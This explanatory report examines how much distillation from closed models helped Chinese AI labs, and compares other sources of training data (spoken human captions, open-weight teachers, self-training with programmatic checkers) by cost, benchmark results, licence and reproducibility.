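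The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, and the rest of the estimate depends on it. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the three laboratories together would have collected about 17 billion tokens. The number of tokens bought also differs from the number used in training. Lambert says that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones.

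Lambert still considers the total substantial. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. But Interconnects concludes that distillation is not "a crucial factor" in these laboratories' post-training. Fitting another model's outputs into a training process is a research problem, and some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse. The best models now also need reinforcement learning at scale, which requires attempts generated by the student itself, and another company's model cannot supply these.

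Lambert went further in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that distillation contributes less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, for instance, probably came too early to have learned from Claude Fable 5. Lambert also doubts that Chinese developers could afford to use the strongest closed models as graders throughout reinforcement learning. These are informed judgements, not measurements, by someone who trains open models, including on synthetic data from other developers' models.

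CNAS takes the companies' behaviour as evidence that distillation works. It argues that well-funded firms in a very competitive market went to great trouble to get Claude's outputs, and that this would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they gained nothing. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that the companies expected a benefit but little evidence of its size, since even a modest gain could justify the cost of API access.

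CNAS explains why nobody can yet isolate the effect. The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Analysts don't have the starting model, the developer's own data or the distilled text, which is scattered across several American services. Even if they had all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The results might also be out of date by the time they arrived, because developers now use teacher models to clean data and grade answers as well as to write examples.

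Comparing finished models does not settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce this pattern if programming skills are easier to extract, but so would a decision by Chinese developers with limited computing power to concentrate on the skills that customers pay for.

On the public evidence, the insiders' view is easier to defend than Washington's. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces computation several-fold, so it is more than a minor convenience, but nothing published shows that it contributed more than Chinese developers' own engineering and reinforcement learning.

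Some American developers also depend on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its supervised fine-tuning. In July, China's commerce ministry accused "many" American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic's accusation implies, Inkling may have learned a little from Claude without Thinking Machines ever querying Claude.

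### When distillation reduces dependence

A developer who has saved a teacher model's answers can keep using them without access to the teacher. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is the attraction for Chinese teams with little computing power, since they can reuse the answer to one expensive query. Developers can train any number of later models on the Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples, whatever OpenAI does with o1.

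A student can replace its teacher for a narrow job, as Share-Captioner replaced GPT-4V for captioning images. At the caption price assumed above, having GPT-4V describe ShareGPT4V's 1.2 million additional images would have cost about $19,000. The researchers instead needed 100,000 captions from GPT-4V, at about $1,600, and roughly 1,100 hours of processor time to train and run Share-Captioner. If an hour costs $2, the total is about $3,800. Share-Captioner still works two years after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4V. However, the researchers gave up accuracy for this independence, since Share-Captioner has a high error rate.

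Losing access to closed models might not do lasting damage to larger developers either. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for laboratories that have come to rely on distillation. Independent laboratories would suffer most, because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have their own video or device data. The essay also predicts that Chinese suppliers would meet any remaining demand for training data.

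Saved data is less useful when the strongest models gain a new skill. Lambert thinks that fine-tuning on a closed model's answers probably helps most when a developer enters an unfamiliar field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. Answers collected from GPT-4V or o1 will not help much there, so the developer has to go back to a provider or find another way to learn the skill. In their paper on distilling o1, the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies that build the strongest models.

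## Training without a closed teacher

A developer who avoids closed models can pay people to write the training data, use an open-weight model as the teacher, or have the student generate its own data and check it with a program. Most projects combine these methods.

### Captions that people speak aloud

The Allen Institute for AI built its Molmo vision-language models without captions from any other vision-language model. As Deitke, Clark and colleagues explain in *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), annotators described 712,000 web images aloud. They spoke for at least 60 seconds per image, later 90, and had seven questions to answer, such as what the text says and what is in the background. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model working only from the transcripts wrote captions averaging 196 words.

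People who type captions tend to mention only a few obvious things, and long paragraphs take them a long time to write. They can also paste in an answer from a closed model, which would defeat the purpose of training without one. Recording spoken captions makes copying harder, although an annotator could still read such an answer aloud.

Deitke and colleagues don't give the cost. One minute per image comes to about 12,000 hours of speech, or $178,000 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. GPT-4o captions for the same images would have cost about $3,200 at the price used earlier for 100,000 captions.

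The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different captions to find out how useful the spoken ones were. The last column shows the model's average score on 11 tests.

| Captions | Images | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT4V and its GPT-4o successor | 158,000 | 74.9 |
| Spoken by people | 178,000 | 76.3 |
| Spoken by people | 712,000 | 76.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o for the same images | 712,000 | 77.5 |

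With a similar number of images, spoken captions beat the ShareGPT captions by 1.4 points. The last row suggests that human authorship had little to do with this, because GPT-4o's captions of PixMo's images worked at least as well as people's. Raters also preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's captions in 55% of the comparisons that produced a winner. Deitke and colleagues credit PixMo's more varied images and GPT-4o's improvement as a captioner. A smaller budget would also have achieved most of the gain, since a quarter of the spoken captions brought 1.4 of the 2.0 points.

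Among finished models, the 7-billion-parameter Molmo-7B-D averaged 77.3 across 11 tests, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which learned partly from GPT-4V's captions, averaged 72.0. The Molmo team made one of those tests, which measures counting. Without it, the averages are 76.6 and 73.7. Molmo scored well below LLaVA-OneVision on mathematical questions about images, at 51.6 against 63.2, probably because its training data contained little advanced reasoning.

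The largest Molmo model, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 81.2 against GPT-4o's 78.5, but their averages are almost equal without the counting test. On Chatbot Arena, an independent site where users vote on answers, Molmo's rating was 98 points lower than GPT-4o's, so it would win about 36% of their contests.

Human data had its clearest advantage in pointing, a skill that closed models lacked. Annotators clicked on every instance of an object in an image, producing 2.3 million questions with points as answers. Molmo learned to count by pointing and scored about 85 on a counting test, compared with 60 for GPT-4o.

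Some of PixMo's data did come from closed models, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that draw 255,000 charts, tables and other documents, and GPT-4o mini wrote questions and answers from the code. The claim to have used no vision-language model holds only in the sense that neither was given an image. Leaving this data out lowered the average from 76.9 to 75.8.

### Molmo's successors

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video. Annotators described short clips aloud and then summarised the whole video. A language model merged the result with the first Molmo's descriptions of single frames. The 104,000 video captions average 924 words, compared with 280 in ShareGPT4Video.

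The 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 averaged 63.1 on 15 video tests, two of which its own team created. GPT-5 scored 70.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.5. LLaVA-Video-7B, which trained on GPT-written captions, scored 52.7. Molmo2 trailed the best open-weight models on long videos. Clark and colleagues blame limited computing power and a shortage of open training data for videos longer than ten minutes.

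They describe all their data as free of distillation from proprietary models. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers to 140,000 questions that people wrote about videos. It worked from a caption, and annotators accepted its answers or asked for changes. Human review makes this different from ordinary distillation, but some of Claude's wording must have stayed in the final answers.

The institute announced Molmo 3 on 3 December 2026. According to Wiggers's *Molmo 3* (2026), the model adds an understanding of three-dimensional space. 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 13 abilities in the institute's tests, and that its training data includes Molmo2's. The tests cover skills such as judging distance and finding the same point from another angle, so Molmo 3 isn't necessarily the better general model. But the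 results show that a small model with public data can lead in areas its developers choose to work on.

### PerceptionLM's open-weight pipeline

Cho and colleagues began with an open-weight teacher for PerceptionLM and paid people to provide the data it could not. A 90-billion-parameter Llama model captioned still images. A text-only model then wrote questions and answers from the captions and from any text that text-recognition software had found in the image. For videos, software cut the footage into clips of about 30 seconds, Llama described individual frames, an early version of PerceptionLM described the clip, and a language model combined the descriptions. Charts and documents make up nearly half of the 66.1 million examples.

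This data worked best for reading text in images, where ten times the computation cut errors by 37%, with no sign of levelling off. The same increase cut errors by 22% on questions about ordinary photographs. Cho and colleagues suggest that reading a document resembles translation, because the pixels correspond directly to text.

They collected 2.9 million human-labelled examples for hard video questions, where ten times the computation cut errors by only 7%. In most of these examples, a person watched a clip and corrected or confirmed a model's answer to a detailed question. The rest describe what one person or object does and when. The table shows the effect on a 3-billion-parameter model.

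| Added training data | Own test of detailed questions | Own tests of describing and timing events | Five existing tests of fine detail | Six tests of reading text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 6.6 | 42.2 | 76.0 |
| Synthetic | 49.8 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 84.0 |
| Synthetic and human | 63.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 83.7 |

The human labels brought very large gains on tests that Cho and colleagues built in the same way as the labels, but only 1.4 points on the existing tests of fine detail, where synthetic data had already added 6.6 points. Despite the poor scaling result, the first several million synthetic examples evidently help with hard video questions, though adding more brings little.

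The 8-billion-parameter PerceptionLM outscored its 90-billion-parameter teacher on scanned documents, 94.6 to 90.1, and on infographics, 80.9 to 67.2. Besides the teacher's captions, it had trained on human-labelled data for such tasks, which the captions could not have replaced. But on MMMU's university-level questions, it scored 46.1 to the teacher's 60.3.

PerceptionLM was less successful with users. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, it scored close to Molmo2 on short-video questions, 68.5 to 69.9, but its preference rating was 204 points lower, which means users would prefer its answer to Molmo2's only about 24% of the time. Its video captions were also much less complete and accurate, scoring 10.9 against 43.2. Clark and colleagues built Molmo2, but their choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

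Molmo2 also needed about one-eighth as much data as PerceptionLM, with 9 million training examples against 72.5 million. Both figures include still images, although GeekWire describes them as counts of videos.

### GPIC's choice of captioner

*GPIC* tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 1,520 of the roughly 100 million images it needed to caption. A language model scored each captioner from 0 to 2, using reference captions that people had made by correcting machine-written drafts. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 1.68 for overall quality, and the 30-billion-parameter one scored 1.73. The smaller model was best at describing positions and matching attributes to objects, and it wrote about 50 captions a second on one H100 processor.

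At $2 an hour, the 1,500 processor hours for the whole collection would cost $3,000. At the GPT-4o price assumed earlier, 100 million captions would cost $450,000. GPIC's images are small and most of its captions are short, so GPT-4o might have cost a third of that, or $150,000, which is still 50 times the cost of the processor hours.

The test didn't include a closed model, so it doesn't show how much quality GPIC lost by not using one. The same Qwen model also filtered out blurred, blank and unsafe images, so its mistakes affect both which images were kept and how they were described.

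However, anyone can repeat the captioning, because the developers published their prompts and store the images rather than links that may stop working. They included only images whose licences allow commercial use and redistribution, and released the dataset under the permissive MIT licence.

### Reasoning traces and the licences behind them

Another advantage of open-weight teachers is that anyone who runs one gets its full reasoning trace, which closed providers hide. OpenThoughts collected its 1.2 million examples this way from Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

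Whether a developer may train on a model's outputs depends on the licence, which can change between versions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allows distillation. Alibaba released QwQ-32B and Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, which sets no conditions on a model's outputs. Meta's early Llama licences prohibited using outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed it, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin its name with "Llama".

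### Training on answers that a program can check

A student can also learn from its own answers if a program can tell which are right. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests.
3. The developer trains the model on the answers that pass.
4. The improved model tries again, usually on harder problems.

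Let $r(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ passes and 0 if it fails. Averaged over the model's own answers to a problem $x$, training on the passing ones moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the direction that raises the model's success rate fastest, so the loop improves the model without any examples from a teacher. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the same idea but updates the model continually. It also usually subtracts the problem's average score from $r(y)$, so that failed answers become less likely.

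The model must sometimes solve a problem to learn from it. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 attempts give an 81% chance of at least one correct answer. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, so the model learns nothing from most such problems. A teacher is most useful for these problems because it can supply the first correct solutions.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, from a base model with rewards of this kind and no example answers. It reported that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages because the checks didn't cover readability, so DeepSeek gave R1 some readable examples to start from.

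The method is also expensive. At $2 a processor hour, the Qwen team's reinforcement learning for its small model would cost about $36,000.

Sometimes a developer can start from the answer and generate the question. For PixMo, a program drew 826,000 clock faces set to random times, so each came with its correct reading. After training on PixMo, Molmo-7B-D read 68% of clocks correctly in photographs and film stills, compared with 3% for GPT-4o and 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the SYNTH dataset, *It's All Training* put new numbers into about 3,000 arithmetic templates and recalculated each solution.

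No program can confirm that a caption, a summary or a piece of advice is right. A developer can use another model as the judge, but repeated rounds of training reinforce any bias in its judgments. Suppose 8% of a captioner's captions contain an invented detail, and the judge passes 90% of these but only 80% of the accurate captions, because invented details make captions livelier. If each new version of the captioner reproduces the mix of captions that passed, the share with an invented detail rises to 9% after one round and 22% after ten.

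Some self-training helps even without an outside check. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that a small Gemma 4 model improved after training on unlabelled photographs, with extra information such as captions available during training. Its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 56.0% on general questions about images, and from 83.2% to 85.0% on POPE, which tests for invented objects. Part of the gain on general questions may come from learning to give short answers in the format the test uses.

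### Costs and results compared

The costs below are the rough estimates given above. The results come from different tests, and only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Source of training data | Cost | Result | Licence | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o captions of PixMo's images | $3,200 for 712,000 | 77.5 on 11 tests | OpenAI bans training competing models | Saved captions last; the model may not |
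| Spoken captions (PixMo) | At least $178,000 for 712,000 | 76.9 on the same tests | No teacher's licence for the descriptions | Public data; new speakers would say different things |
| Open-weight captioner (GPIC) | $3,000 for about 100 million | Caption quality 1.68 out of 2; no test against a closed captioner | Apache 2.0 for the model, MIT for the data | High: public weights, prompts and images |
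| Open-weight captions and human labels (PerceptionLM) | Unpublished | Close to its teacher or better on most image tests, worse on MMMU | Llama's conditions | High for the synthetic part |
| Open-weight reasoning traces (OpenThoughts) | Unpublished | 53% on AIME 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter student | Apache 2.0 | High: public weights and data |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | $36,000 for one small model | 67.6% on AIME 2024 | No teacher's licence | Repeatable method, but runs vary |

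An open-weight model is the obvious choice for writing captions in bulk. Paying people makes most sense for correcting a sample of machine-written text and for teaching skills that no available teacher model has, as was the case with pointing in 2024. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming, preferably after some training on an open-weight teacher's traces.

### Dependence at one remove

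A developer who downloads the teacher no longer has to worry about price rises, unannounced model changes or account closures. But the teacher may have learned from a closed model. SYNTH's generators learned from an unnamed frontier model, and Kimi may have learned from Claude. Web pages used for pretraining also contain many chatbot answers, so a model can learn from closed models even if its developer never queried one.

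This inheritance matters more for accuracy and research than for contracts. A closed model's mistake can pass through an open-weight model to the student, and nobody can trace it if the open-weight model's developer keeps its data private.

The supply of strong open-weight teachers is concentrated too. Most of the open vision-language families that *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares, including Qwen, InternVL, GLM and Kimi, come from Chinese laboratories. These laboratories can't withdraw the weights they have released, but they could keep their next models closed. Developers could then still use the older models as teachers, but those models would gradually fall behind.

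Even Molmo2's best versions are built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. A version built on the Allen Institute's own OLMo averaged 59.7 on the video tests, 3.4 points lower than the Qwen-based model. All versions also train on about a million text examples from Tulu, the institute's post-training collection, and GPT-4o and Claude wrote some of the data in Tulu 3. Unlike the developers of most open-weight models, the institute publishes this data, so another group could remove the examples written by closed models, retrain, and measure how much those examples had contributed.
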